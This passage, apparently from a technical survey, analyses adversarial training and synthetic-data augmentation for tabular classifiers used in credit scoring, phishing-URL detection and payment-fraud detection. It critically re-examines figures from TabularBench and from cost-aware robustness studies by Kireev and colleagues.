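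Both changes came from STG approving far more loans after adversarial training. In 1,000 decisions, it refused 240 fewer good borrowers but missed 98 more defaults. That makes 142 more correct decisions, which is exactly the rise in accuracy. Because four in five borrowers repay, approving more people raises accuracy almost automatically.

A shift in the decision threshold explains most of STG's change, as it does TabTransformer's. Under the same bell-curve assumption, if the standard STG network's threshold were raised until it refused only 46 good borrowers, it would catch about 43 defaults, compared with 34 for the adversarially trained network. Adversarial training did make the network worse at ranking applicants, as the fall in AUC also indicates, but by much less than the drop in recall suggests. Lowering the adversarially trained network's threshold would recover most of the lost recall.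 It is unknown how many of the recovered defaults the network would still catch under attack, because CAA attacked it only at its original threshold.

### Natural error and boundary error

The idea that making a network robust lowers its ordinary accuracy comes from image classification. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified about 87% of unmodified CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with about 95% for the same network with standard training.

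*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example in which this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. One column agrees with the correct class, say, 95% of the time, and a small change cannot reverse it. Many other columns are each only very weakly related to the class, but together they identify it almost perfectly. A classifier that adds up the weak columns is nearly always right on ordinary rows, but an attacker can shift each of them slightly and reverse the total. A robust classifier has to ignore the weak columns, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

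Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) split the error into two parts in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of rows that the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change could push across the decision boundary. The TRADES training method minimises the ordinary loss on the unmodified row plus a penalty for how much an attack changes the prediction. The defender chooses the weight on the penalty according to how much accuracy they are willing to give up.

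The equation is true by definition and doesn't imply that one part must grow when the other shrinks. Whether it does depends on the data. If a wide gap separates the classes, both errors can be small. If many rows lie near the most accurate boundary, moving the boundary away from them means misclassifying some.

Here is the split for the loan networks, as percentages of defaults because the benchmark did not include attacks on good borrowers. CAA only approximates the worst possible attack, so the true boundary error may be higher.

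| Network | Natural + boundary error, standard | Natural + boundary error, adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TabTransformer | 30.5 + 61.6 = 92.1 | 26.1 + 3.6 = 29.7 |
| RLN | 31.7 + 68.3 = 100 | 30.5 + 6.5 = 37.0 |
| VIME | 33.0 + 64.6 = 97.6 | 34.5 + 55.1 = 89.6 |
| STG | 33.6 + 12.8 = 46.4 | 84.4 + 3.5 = 87.9 |
| TabNet | 32.6 + 67.0 = 99.6 | 100 + 0 = 100 |

TabTransformer and RLN fit the theory reasonably well once the good borrowers are included. Their boundary error on defaults almost disappeared, while accuracy on all loans fell by 4.3 points for TabTransformer and 1.3 for RLN. Both drops are smaller than the eight points on CIFAR-10, although the small training budget may have limited them.

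Adversarial training may also reduce accuracy less on the loan data because the attacker can't change 19 of the columns. In the example by Tsipras and colleagues, the classifier has only one column that the attacker can't reverse. A network that shifts its weight onto the unchangeable columns becomes harder to attack and may lose little accuracy. Comparing which columns each network relies on before and after adversarial training would test this explanation.

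STG shows a weakness in using the equation on unbalanced data. Its boundary error on defaults fell from 12.8 to 3.5 after adversarial training, but only because the model then classified few defaults correctly even without an attack. Its natural error over all loans also fell, from 35.4% to 21.2%. Someone who looked only at these two figures would conclude that adversarial training had improved STG in both respects. The theory assumes a single error rate over a single set of rows, but a lender needs to measure errors on defaulters and repayers separately.

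### A second measurement of the cost

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, measured the cost on a different subset of Lending Club loans, 396,030 in all. They trained logistic regression, a plain neural network and a small transformer, and averaged the results over five train-test splits. One row in five of the training data was adversarial. They used four attacks:

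- FGSM, which takes one large gradient step;
- PGD;
- DeepFool;
- salt-and-pepper noise, which sets some columns to their lowest or highest value.

A fifth training regime mixed all four. The attacks could change only features an applicant might plausibly misstate, such as income, debt-to-income ratio, card balances and loan purpose.

The worst-attack column below gives the share of defaults caught under whichever of the four attacks did the most damage.

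| Model and training | AUC | Defaults caught, no attack | Defaults caught, worst attack | Good borrowers refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network, standard | 0.901 | 77.3% | 69.7% | 17.5% |
| Neural network, FGSM | 0.897 | 68.4% | 62.9% | 11.2% |
| Neural network, DeepFool | 0.900 | 78.7% | 76.0% | 19.0% |
| Neural network, mixed | 0.899 | 71.9% | 69.6% | 13.8% |
| Transformer, standard | 0.905 | 75.9% | 50.5% | 16.0% |
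| Transformer, FGSM | 0.901 | 68.4% | 64.6% | 11.4% |
| Transformer, DeepFool | 0.903 | 72.2% | 70.6% | 13.7% |
| Transformer, mixed | 0.903 | 75.0% | 72.8% | 15.7% |

The most encouraging result came from the transformer with mixed training, which caught 72.8% of defaults under the worst attack, up from 50.5%, while its results on ordinary applications barely changed. Across all three model types, adversarial training lowered AUC by at most 0.006. In TabularBench, the three networks that kept working also lost 0.006 or less, so two research groups have found that the loss in ranking ability can be small.

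Niewzwaag and colleagues describe the trade-off as "sometimes favourable" because the FGSM-trained transformer was more accurate than the standard one on ordinary applications, 0.846 against 0.824. Per 1,000 applications with 200 defaults, it refuses about 37 fewer good borrowers than the standard one and misses about 15 more defaults. STG shifted in the same way, but by more.

Some of the robustness in the study is also an artefact of the attack. The FGSM-trained transformer catches 94.4% of defaults under an FGSM attack but only 68.4% with no attack. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack shifts the columns by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. The share of good borrowers approved is identical with no attack and under FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, so these attacks must have changed only the defaulters' rows. A model that detects the shift can therefore identify the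 defaulters. The worst-attack column limits this problem but doesn't remove it, and in any case a robust score shouldn't exceed the score without an attack.

The AUC of about 0.90 is another reason for caution, since the five networks in TabularBench scored only 0.71 to 0.72 on Lending Club loans after standard training. The data may still contain information that reveals the outcome, a common problem with prepared versions of this dataset. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed the loan's issue date for that reason but kept the applicant's zip code, whereas Simonetto and colleagues considered the address too detailed to be useful. If some column reveals the outcome and the attack doesn't alter that column, a model can stay accurate and robust by relying on it, and the study would understate how much adversarial training reduces accuracy.

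The attacks also changed income and the debt-to-income ratio independently, although the ratio is calculated from income. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are only stylised versions of real manipulation. They repeated the experiment on loans from Prosper, another lending platform, and again found that mixed training gave the most balanced protection, although the models were much less accurate overall on those loans.

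## Phishing URLs: adding synthetic rows to the training data

On the loan data, adversarial training on real rows left VIME nearly as easy to attack as before and made STG and TabNet worse. TabularBench also tries mixing artificial rows into the training data. The phishing data suit this test because they are the smallest set in the benchmark, with 5,715 phishing addresses and as many legitimate ones. Simonetto and colleagues use three quarters of these, about 8,570 rows, for training and validation.

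Some columns describe the URL, such as its length, its port, how often "www" or "&" occurs, and whether it contains a brand name. Others, such as the page rank and whether Google has indexed the page, come from outside services. Seven of the 14 rules that link columns are linear, like the one about hostname length, and the other seven are "if" rules, like the one about "http" and slashes.

### Why extra data should help

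The idea comes from image classification. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) compared image classifiers trained on smaller and smaller parts of three datasets. The classifiers needed far more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy without one. A plausible reason is that a robust classifier has to be right everywhere within ε of each point, not only at the point itself, so it needs more information about the space between the training examples.

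New labelled images are expensive, so researchers turned to generated ones. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) sets out three conditions that together are enough for generated images to help:

- the classifier that labels them is accurate enough;
- they rarely happen to fool that classifier;
- the generator produces realistic images often enough.

Synthetic data doesn't seem to need much realism to improve robustness. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), researchers drew images from a simple Gaussian fit to each class, and robust accuracy rose at every mix with 50% to 90% real images. They argued that common augmentation techniques help less because the altered images stay too close to the originals.

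*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes cases in which more training data makes adversarially trained models generalise worse, so the benefit of extra data for tables needs to be measured.

### Six ways to make a row

Three of TabularBench's six methods are generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network turns random numbers into artificial rows while a second learns to distinguish them from real rows, and each improves by training against the other.

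WGAN is the simplest of the three. Its second network scores each row, and the difference between the average scores of real and synthetic rows estimates how far apart the two distributions are. WGAN was not designed for tables, so Simonetto and colleagues first scale the numerical columns and one-hot encode the categorical ones.

TableGAN adds a third network, a classifier that learns how the label depends on the other columns. The classifier helps train the generator to avoid rows whose label doesn't fit, such as a URL that has all the features of phishing but is labeled "legitimate".

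Numerical columns in tables often have several peaks, so CTGAN finds the peaks and records each value by its position relative to one of them. Categories are often unbalanced, so CTGAN generates rows for a chosen category and samples the categories in proportion to the logarithm of their frequency, which makes rare ones come up much more often than they do in the data.

TVAE is a variational autoencoder. One network compresses a real row into a few numbers, and a second network rebuilds the row from them. Feeding random numbers to the second network then produces new rows. TVAE prepares the columns the same way CTGAN does.

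GOGGLE learns a graph in which each column is a node and an edge means that one column depends on another. It then generates each column from its neighbours in the graph.

Cutmix creates new rows without training a model. For images, it pastes a patch of one picture into another and mixes the labels in proportion. The tabular version builds a row from two rows of the same class, taking a random half of the columns from one and the rest from the other. The new row's label is as reliable as the original labels, but its combination of values may be impossible. If one phishing address has 80 characters and a 40-character hostname, and another has 25 characters and a 15-character hostname, the mixed row can have a 40-character hostname in a 25-character address.

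### Generators that obey the rules

Generative models also produce rows that break the rules. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens with the same five generators. The table gives the percentage of generated rows that broke at least one rule.

| Generator | Phishing | Intensive care | Loans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WGAN | 11.1 | 98.2 | 100.0 |
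| TableGAN | 4.9 | 96.4 | 6.1 |
| CTGAN | 3.1 | 99.9 | 11.8 |
| TVAE | 3.0 | 99.9 | 3.9 |
| GOGGLE | 5.9 | 78.2 | 13.1 |

To prevent this, they add a layer to the end of the generator that corrects each row. The layer goes through the columns in an order the user chooses and changes a value only if it breaks the rules, given the columns already set. For example, suppose an address must be at least as long as its hostname and a hostname must have at least 4 characters (an invented rule).

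1. Before any generation, combine the rules to get one that mentions only the first column. Here, the address must have at least 4 characters.
2. Set the address length. If the generator proposes 30, it stays.
3. Set the hostname length, which must now lie between 4 and 30. If the generator proposes 41, the layer lowers it to 30.

Without step 1, the layer could accept a 3-character address, for which no valid hostname exists. The generator can train with the layer in place because gradients pass through it. With the layer in place, every row satisfied the rules, and generation took about as long as before.

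The layer also made GOGGLE's rows slightly more useful for training. When Stoian and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on generated rows and tested them on real ones, the layer raised the average F1 from 0.344 to 0.409 for GOGGLE but left it almost unchanged for CTGAN (0.517 and 0.516). Even after the layer made the rows valid, classifiers could still distinguish them from real ones with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.94.

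The layer handles only linear inequalities, so it can't enforce half of the phishing rules. Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the Convexity Assumption*, extended it to rules with "or", which also covers "if" rules. Such rules can leave gaps in the range of allowed values, and the new layer moves a value in a gap to the nearer edge. If a loan's term must be 36 or 60 months, a generated term of 40 becomes 36 and one of 50 becomes 60. In 13 of their 25 combinations of generator and dataset, more than half of the uncorrected rows broke a rule. The new layer removed every violation and raised F1 by up to 21.4%. It still can't express the loan installment formula, which multiplies columns together.

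Neither paper tests robustness to attacks. TabularBench offers synthetic data generated with and without the constraints but doesn't compare the two, so it is unknown whether valid synthetic rows make a better defence than invalid ones.

### Mixing the rows

Simonetto and colleagues generated 100 artificial rows for every real one, or 1,143,000 for the phishing data. Each training batch is half real and half artificial, a mix at the lower end of the range that worked for images. A batch with 256 real rows also has 256 artificial ones, and in adversarial training 128 of each are attacked.

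The network trains on the same 8,570 real rows in every epoch, but there are enough synthetic rows for about 130 epochs without a repeat, which is the method's main appeal for a small dataset.

### Phishing results

The table shows how adversarial training affects the five phishing detectors before any synthetic rows are added. Each cell gives the value after standard training, then after adversarial training. The last column is the share of legitimate URLs that the detector flags as phishing, calculated from accuracy and recall.

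| Network | Robust accuracy | Accuracy | MCC | Legitimate addresses flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabTransformer | 8.9% → 56.7% | 0.940 → 0.931 | 0.880 → 0.862 | 6% → 8% |
| RLN | 10.8% → 56.2% | 0.945 → 0.933 | 0.891 → 0.867 | 6% → 9% |
| VIME | 49.5% → 69.8% | 0.928 → 0.925 | 0.856 → 0.850 | 7% → 8% |
| STG | 58.0% → 90.0% | 0.920 → 0.862 | 0.839 → 0.734 | 9% → 22% |
| TabNet | 11.0% → 91.8% | 0.946 → 0.700 | 0.892 → 0.495 | 5% → 59% |

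The trade-off is good for TabTransformer, RLN and VIME, which gain 20 to 48 points of robust accuracy and lose about one point of accuracy or less.

STG's 90.0% is the best score from a detector that someone might use, but adversarial training makes it flag many more legitimate addresses. This would be a bigger problem in practice than in the test, where half of the addresses are phishing. Suppose 10 addresses in 1,000 are phishing. Both versions of STG would catch about nine of them, but the standard one would flag about 93 legitimate addresses and the adversarially trained one about 217. TabNet's 91.8% is nearly meaningless because the network also flags most legitimate addresses.

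The next table adds the artificial rows. It gives robust accuracy after adversarial training, in per cent.

| Network | Real rows only | WGAN | TableGAN | CTGAN | TVAE | GOGGLE | Cutmix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabTransformer | 56.7 | 56.9 | 40.9 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 54.1 | 40.3 |
| RLN | 56.2 | 54.7 | 55.5 | 62.5 | 59.8 | 66.1 | 60.8 |
| VIME | 69.8 | 65.0 | 64.5 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 73.7 | 68.6 |
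| STG | 90.0 | 81.2 | 80.9 | 79.8 | 79.5 | 85.6 | 42.7 |
| TabNet | 91.8 | 89.6 | 0.0 | 89.9 | 87.2 | 66.5 | 89.7 |

With adversarial training, adding GOGGLE's synthetic rows raises RLN's robust accuracy from 56.2% to 66.1%, while its clean accuracy falls only slightly, from 0.933 to 0.927. RLN still flags about 9% of legitimate addresses, so the gain doesn't come from flagging more addresses as phishing. The synthetic rows don't help under standard training, where RLN's robust accuracy is 3.9% with them, lower than the 10.8% with real rows.

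TabTransformer gains about as much from CTGAN, but its accuracy falls from 0.931 to 0.916. VIME gains only four points from GOGGLE and loses two points of accuracy. Small differences in this table mean little, because each score comes from a single trained network and the evaluation seems to use about 1,000 phishing addresses per network, which gives a sampling error of about three points either way.

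Synthetic rows partly reverse the effect of adversarial training on STG. Its robust accuracy is 85.6% and its accuracy 88.2% with GOGGLE's rows, compared with 81.2% and 89.6% with WGAN's. A defender who finds 22% false alarms too many could choose one of these models.

Seven networks have almost the same scores, with a robust accuracy of 89% to 90% and an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.86. One is STG after adversarial training on real rows, and the other six are TabNets trained with artificial rows, three adversarially and three normally. They may have learned the same rule, based on a few columns that the attack can't change. On a 0-to-1 scale, flipping a yes-or-no column, such as whether Google has indexed the page, takes twice the attacker's budget. A real phisher could change that column by getting the page indexed.

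### The other datasets

Artificial rows helped most on the loan data, where they raised VIME's robust accuracy after adversarial training from 10.4% to at least 52.9% with each of the six methods, and to 76.8% with CTGAN. They also reduced the share of VIME's correctly predicted defaults that the attack flipped from 84% to between 3% and 14%.

CTGAN's figure makes it look better than it is, however, because the network also refuses many more people. Each cell below gives robust accuracy after adversarial training, followed by the number of good borrowers refused in 1,000 applications of which 200 will default.

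| Network | Real rows only | CTGAN | TVAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabTransformer | 70.3%, 358 | 78.5%, 435 | 66.5%, 318 |
| RLN | 63.0%, 311 | 54.3%, 368 | 64.3%, 300 |
| VIME | 10.4%, 280 | 76.8%, 426 | 66.1%, 309 |
| STG | 12.1%, 46 | 81.2%, 462 | 67.8%, 312 |

TVAE looks like the better choice for a lender. With its synthetic rows, all four networks have a robust accuracy of 64% to 68% and refuse 300 to 318 good borrowers, regardless of how they performed after adversarial training on real rows alone. Most generators lower RLN's robust accuracy. CTGAN lowers it to 54.3%, and GOGGLE, which worked best with RLN on phishing, lowers it to 32.0%.

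The networks trained on CTGAN's rows probably refuse so many people loans because CTGAN generates too many defaulters. When Simonetto and colleagues compared three generators, the share of defaults among CTGAN's loans was 29 percentage points higher than among TableGAN's, so it was at least 29%, compared with 20% in the real data. CTGAN picks categories by log frequency when it trains. If it does this for the label too, defaults would make up about 47% of its training rows, which would have this effect. In the botnet data, the same sampling would raise the share of botnet traffic from 0.7% to more than a third, which may be why several networks trained on CTGAN's rows flag nearly everything. Sampling can't be the full explanation there, because TVAE doesn't sample this way and its rows had a similar effect.

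Simonetto and colleagues found that CTGAN is the best augmentation for ordinary performance, but they measured performance by recall, which rises when a network flags more inputs. Adding CTGAN's rows lowered the AUC of all five loan networks after standard training.

TVAE also helped on the intensive-care data. VIME's recall is 72.1% with or without TVAE's rows, but with them the attack flips the prediction for 14% of the patients VIME had flagged, down from 28%. This raises robust accuracy from 52.1% to 61.8%. VIME also wrongly predicts death for about 21% of survivors, up from 17%. With CTGAN's rows, VIME and the adversarially trained RLN predict that every patient will die.

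Botnet detectors had little left to gain from synthetic rows after adversarial training, except for TabNet. TabNet was useless for botnet detection after adversarial training on real rows, but with standard training and rows from TableGAN, it had a robust accuracy of 95.3% and an MCC of 0.967.

### Three claims and the per-model scores

The detailed scores reported by Simonetto and colleagues don't support their conclusion that Cutmix is the best augmentation for robustness, which they base on its being "often the best (in 7/20 scenarios)". The table below compares the adversarially trained versions of four networks on the loan, phishing and intensive-care data, for a total of 12 comparisons. It leaves out TabNet because many of its versions are near-constant classifiers, and the botnet data because the usable scores there are nearly tied.

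| Rows added | Highest robust accuracy | Better than real rows only | Worse than real rows only | Flags every row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTGAN | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| TVAE | 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| GOGGLE | 2 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| WGAN | 0 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Cutmix | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| TableGAN | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 |

Cutmix never comes first, and it does worse than real rows alone in eight of the 12 cases. The remaining first place goes to STG on phishing, without synthetic rows. A labelling error could explain why these results disagree with the paper's claim about Cutmix, because CTGAN is missing from the legend of the figure behind that claim and comes first about as often as the paper says Cutmix does.

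The table makes Cutmix look slightly worse than it is, because networks trained with it often flag fewer rows. This lowers robust accuracy even when the attack does no more damage. On the intensive-care data, TabTransformer's robust accuracy falls from 65.1% to 50.8% with Cutmix, but the attack flips about 15% of the flagged patients with or without it.

Another claim is that standard training with synthetic rows can beat adversarial training on real rows, for example on phishing with GOGGLE or CTGAN. Within the same network, this is false for GOGGLE and true for CTGAN only with TabNet, whose robust accuracy of 94.8% comes with an accuracy of 0.699. TabNet's results with Cutmix rows support the claim better. Standard training with these rows gives a robust accuracy of 89.3% and an accuracy of 0.860, which is far more useful than the 91.8% and 0.700 from adversarial training on real rows.

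Elsewhere, synthetic rows clearly made up for leaving out adversarial training only where adversarial training had gone wrong, namely for STG on loans and intensive care and for TabNet on botnet traffic. On the loan and intensive-care data, STG also did better with standard training on real rows alone than with adversarial training, so the synthetic rows account for little of its improvement. For TabTransformer, RLN and VIME on the loan, phishing and intensive-care data, no set of synthetic rows made up for leaving out adversarial training.

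The evidence supports the claim that no augmentation method is best everywhere. On every dataset, the best method depends on the network, and RLN's results with GOGGLE show that a method that works for one network can fail badly on another. TVAE is the safest default in these results because it beats training on real rows alone most often and makes none of the 12 networks useless. A defender would still have to train several versions and attack each one.

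### The unexplained WGAN collapse

TabNet flags no one on the loan data after standard training with WGAN's synthetic rows. Simonetto and colleagues compared those rows with the "healthy" ones from TableGAN and CTGAN but found no explanation.

TabNet failed on loans whichever method made the artificial rows, so the comparison had no successful case to use as a reference. After standard training, TabNet caught only 1.6% of defaults with TableGAN's rows and 4.2% with CTGAN's. Its MCC was 0.015 and 0.031, barely above the cutoff for a collapse, against 0.262 with real rows only. The other four networks trained normally on WGAN's rows, with MCCs between 0.21 and 0.25. TabNet's failure across methods still needs explaining.

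The statistical tests couldn't have settled the matter either. They seem to cover about half a million rows per generator, and at that size almost any difference is statistically significant. Nearly every p-value was 0.000, for both healthy and problematic generators. The tests also compared the generators only with each other, not with real loans.

In measurements by Stoian and colleagues, every loan row that WGAN generated broke a rule, a flaw the tests did not cover. This flaw alone can't explain TabNet's poor results. TabNet did just as badly with rows from TVAE, only 3.9% of which broke a rule, and it worked well on botnet traffic after standard training with WGAN's rows.

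### Stronger attacks

The reruns of CAA with larger budgets also show whether the gains hold against a stronger attacker. For each network, Simonetto and colleagues compared two adversarially trained versions, the most robust one with artificial rows and the one with real rows only. They changed ε, the number of gradient steps or the number of search generations, one at a time.

On the phishing dataset, giving the attack more steps or a longer search had little effect on networks trained with synthetic rows. Under these stronger attacks, TabTransformer, RLN and VIME were still more robust when trained with synthetic rows than with real rows alone. At larger perturbation limits (ε), every network except STG was more robust with synthetic rows than without them. At ε = 5, TabNet's robust accuracy stayed above 40% with synthetic rows and fell to 0% without them.

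An ε of 5 is a very large budget for this data, because it lets an attacker move 25 of the 63 columns across their full 0-to-1 range. The resulting row might have little in common with the original URL. The results at ε = 1 matter more, since that is the smallest budget at which an attacker can flip a yes-or-no column.

The comparison also favours synthetic rows somewhat, because Simonetto and colleagues picked the best of six augmented versions by its score under attack and compared it with a single version without augmentation. Some of the best version's lead will be luck, although probably not all of a ten-point lead like RLN's.

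In their paper on CAA, Simonetto and colleagues found that extra search generations lowered the robust accuracy of the undefended phishing detectors VIME and STG. These models' scores of 49.5% and 58.0% after standard training are therefore too high, and adversarial training may have helped them more than the benchmark's main results suggest.

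## Fraud detection: training against categorical changes and attacker costs

A fraudster can change the email address on an online order for a few cents, while switching to a different type of stolen payment card costs about $20 on darknet markets. An L2 budget treats these changes as equal because both are category switches. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) instead put a price on each change and train networks against an attacker who has a limited budget or seeks a profit.

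### A price for every change

The cost c(x, x′) of turning row x into row x′ is the sum of the prices of the individual changes. A *cost-bounded* attacker accepts any row that flips the model's decision and costs at most ε, which is now an amount of money.

A *utility-bounded* attacker also considers the gain g(x) from a successful attack, such as the amount of the fraudulent payment, and goes ahead only if the profit reaches a margin τ:

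g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

This gives each row its own budget, g(x) − τ. An attacker who only wants to break even (τ = 0) would buy a $20 card to get a $200 payment through, but not a $15 payment. A cost-bounded attacker with $30 would buy the card in both cases and lose $5 on the $15 payment.

Kireev and colleagues set the price of each change an attacker can make themselves. In IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of around 600,000 online payments, changing the device type costs $0.10, the email domain $0.20 and the card type $20. In a dataset of home-loan applications from the lender Home Credit, changing the weekday of the application costs $0.10, a false education record costs $1,000, and raising a credit score costs $10,000 per step. The third dataset describes 3,400 Twitter accounts, some of them bots, whose owners can buy likes and retweets.

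The attack is a greedy search that tries each possible single change to the row, keeps the one that moves the model's score furthest per dollar, and repeats. It needs only the model's scores, so it also works on tree-based models. Against TabNet, the rows it found cost the attacker 3% more on average than the cheapest possible ones.

On the Twitter data, an attacker with $1,000 per account got past undefended models 80% of the time. An attacker who would spend no more than they stood to gain, as measured by the account's followers, succeeded only 22% of the time. On IEEE-CIS, the success rate was about 56% for both an attacker with $30 and one who wanted to break even.

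### Training against a priced attack

The search needs thousands of model queries per row, which is too slow for adversarial training. To use PGD instead, Kireev and colleagues replace the set of affordable rows with a larger, continuous region:

1. Encode each category as a one-hot group and allow fractions in it.
2. Price a partial switch in proportion to its size. The price is the cheapest switch out of the current category, multiplied by half the total change in the group. A full switch turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, a total change of 2, so it costs the full price.
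3. Give each numerical column one price per unit for increases and another for decreases.
4. After every PGD step, move the row back to the nearest point that costs no more than ε.

The relaxed price is never higher than the real one, so the region contains every row the attacker can afford. It also contains many rows that can't exist. If a new card type costs $20 and the budget is $10, the attack can't complete the switch, but it can set "Mastercard" to 1 while leaving "Visa" at 1, a total change of 1 that costs $10. The network then uses capacity to defend against payments made with two card types at once.

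For a utility-bounded attacker, training works the same way, except that each row has its own budget. The model trains against stronger attacks on more valuable payments and trains normally on payments worth less than τ.

### Is training better than deleting the columns?

Instead of using adversarial training, a defender could blank out every column the attacker can change. The resulting model is immune to these attacks, so adversarial training is worthwhile only if it produces a more accurate model. Kireev and colleagues measured the accuracy of a model with those columns blanked out and of a model trained with no defense.

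| Data | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, changeable columns blanked | Accuracy, guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| IEEE-CIS payments | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home Credit loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

On the Twitter data, blanking the columns lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the study trained no defence there. Few robustness studies include this comparison, which can show that a complicated defence is unnecessary.

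On IEEE-CIS, the columns an attacker can change add seven points of accuracy, so that is the most a defence can gain by keeping them. Cost-bounded training worked as intended, and attackers made a profit only if they spent more than the budget used in training. But the network trained against a $30 budget lost so much accuracy that blanking the columns would have given a more accurate model. An attacker can make all three changes for $20.30, so a network that resists a $30 attacker can't rely on any of those columns.

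On the home loans, the average successful attack on an undefended model earned $400,000 to $600,000, far more than the changes cost. Cost-bounded training barely reduced these profits, and with a budget of $4,000 it increased them. Utility-bounded training worked better. With a profit margin of $1 million, which limited the attacks in training to the largest loans, it lowered the attack success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy. It also gave some protection against cost-bounded attackers, so Kireev and colleagues recommend it when the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants.

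They argue that the defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that is robust when changes are cheap is also robust when they are more expensive. This is true, but underestimating the costs also makes the network ignore columns that few attackers would pay to change.

### Categories with individual prices

Standard gradient attacks handle categorical features badly even when attacker costs are ignored. In tests by He and colleagues on two mostly categorical datasets, most attacks altered the numerical columns and left the categorical ones almost unchanged. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) attributes this to the large L2 distance between categories.

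Another weakness of the 2022 relaxation is that it charges the lowest price for every switch out of a category, although prices can vary widely. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) give each switch its own price in a *cost matrix*. A Yahoo email address costs $0.12 from an online shop. An earthlink.net address costs about $50, because the buyer needs a contract with the internet provider. New users can't get an rr.com address, so its price is infinite.

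Cat-PGD represents a category as a mixture whose shares are at least 0 and add up to 1. The cost of a mixture is the average of the category prices, weighted by the shares. Switching fully to earthlink.net costs $50, so a $10 budget allows a share of at most 20%. The older relaxation would allow a full switch for $0.12. After each gradient step, Cat-PGD alternates between restoring a valid mixture and bringing the cost back within budget. Numerical columns are also split into ten bins and treated as categories.

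The mixtures are still not real rows, but the exact alternative, greedy search, is too slow. It takes 1 to 10 seconds per row, so one pass over 100,000 rows would take at least about 28 hours.

With a $10 budget on IEEE-CIS, Cat-PGD training raised TabNet's accuracy under attack from 40.1% to 72.6% and lowered its ordinary accuracy from 79.0% to 74.9%. These scores should be interpreted differently from TabularBench's robust accuracy because they appear to cover both classes, which are equally common in the test set, and only fraudsters attack. A model that misses every fraud can therefore still score about 40%.

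### Passing robustness to trees

Random forests and boosted trees are more accurate than TabNet on this data, but they have no gradient for Cat-PGD to follow. Kireev and colleagues therefore train a network and give the output of its first layer to the trees. This layer turns each category into an *embedding*, a short list of numbers. They discard the later layers because these would lose information that the trees could use.

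Training alternates between two steps. The first keeps the embeddings fixed and trains the rest of the network on unperturbed rows. The second perturbs the rows with Cat-PGD and updates only the embeddings. Ordinary adversarial training of the whole network gave less robust trees, probably because the later layers, which the trees don't use, provide part of the network's robustness.

The table shows how this might work for email domains. The prices are from the study, but the embeddings are invented. Each domain's embedding is a single number, and higher numbers mean riskier domains.

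| Domain | Price of switching to it | After ordinary training | After training under attack | After merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yahoo.com | $0.12 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| hotmail.com | $0.12 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| earthlink.net | $50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| rr.com | impossible | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

After ordinary training, a fraudster with a Yahoo address can look much safer to the network by buying a Hotmail address for $0.12. Adversarial training penalises the network for this difference, which moves the embeddings of the two email providers closer together. Having similar embeddings would be enough for a smooth network but not for a tree, which can split at 0.50 and so treat 0.48 and 0.52 differently.

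A merging step removes this possibility. It measures the distance between every pair of embeddings, sets a threshold at a chosen percentile of the distances, groups the categories within the threshold of each other, and replaces the embeddings in each group with their average. Yahoo and Hotmail are 0.04 apart and both become 0.50, so no split can separate them. The tree can still treat rr.com as a sign of an honest customer, which a fraudster can't fake. With a threshold of 0.23, earthlink.net would join Yahoo and Hotmail, and the tree would lose information that an attacker with a $10 budget could not have exploited.

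The trees then train on the merged embeddings with their standard algorithm and no attacks. The budgets in the next table are $10 for IEEE-CIS, $1 for fraudulent bank-account applications and $100 for simulated card purchases. LightGBM is a boosted-tree model. Each cell gives accuracy with ordinary inputs, then with robust embeddings.

| Data and model | No attack | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
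| IEEE-CIS, random forest | 83.6% → 81.0% | 48.0% → 81.0% |
| IEEE-CIS, LightGBM | 81.2% → 79.3% | 53.9% → 78.5% |
| Bank accounts, random forest | 72.3% → 65.8% | 42.8% → 65.8% |
| Bank accounts, LightGBM | 74.1% → 68.1% | 49.2% → 67.5% |
| Card purchases, random forest | 78.0% → 73.4% | 55.2% → 66.7% |
| Card purchases, LightGBM | 83.1% → 79.6% | 69.9% → 72.5% |

On IEEE-CIS, LightGBM with robust embeddings is more accurate than the adversarially trained TabNet both with and without an attack, and the embeddings took less than ten minutes to train. For LightGBM, the defence raises overall accuracy once about 7% of fraudsters attack. This threshold is about 25% for bank accounts and 57% for card purchases, where the embeddings help much less.

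Several models score exactly the same with and without an attack, so the attack changed none of their decisions. The embeddings may keep only the information that attackers can't alter, as intended, or the trees may have stopped using the changeable columns. The 2023 study doesn't include forests trained without those columns, a comparison that was very useful in 2022, so it is unclear how much the embeddings add.

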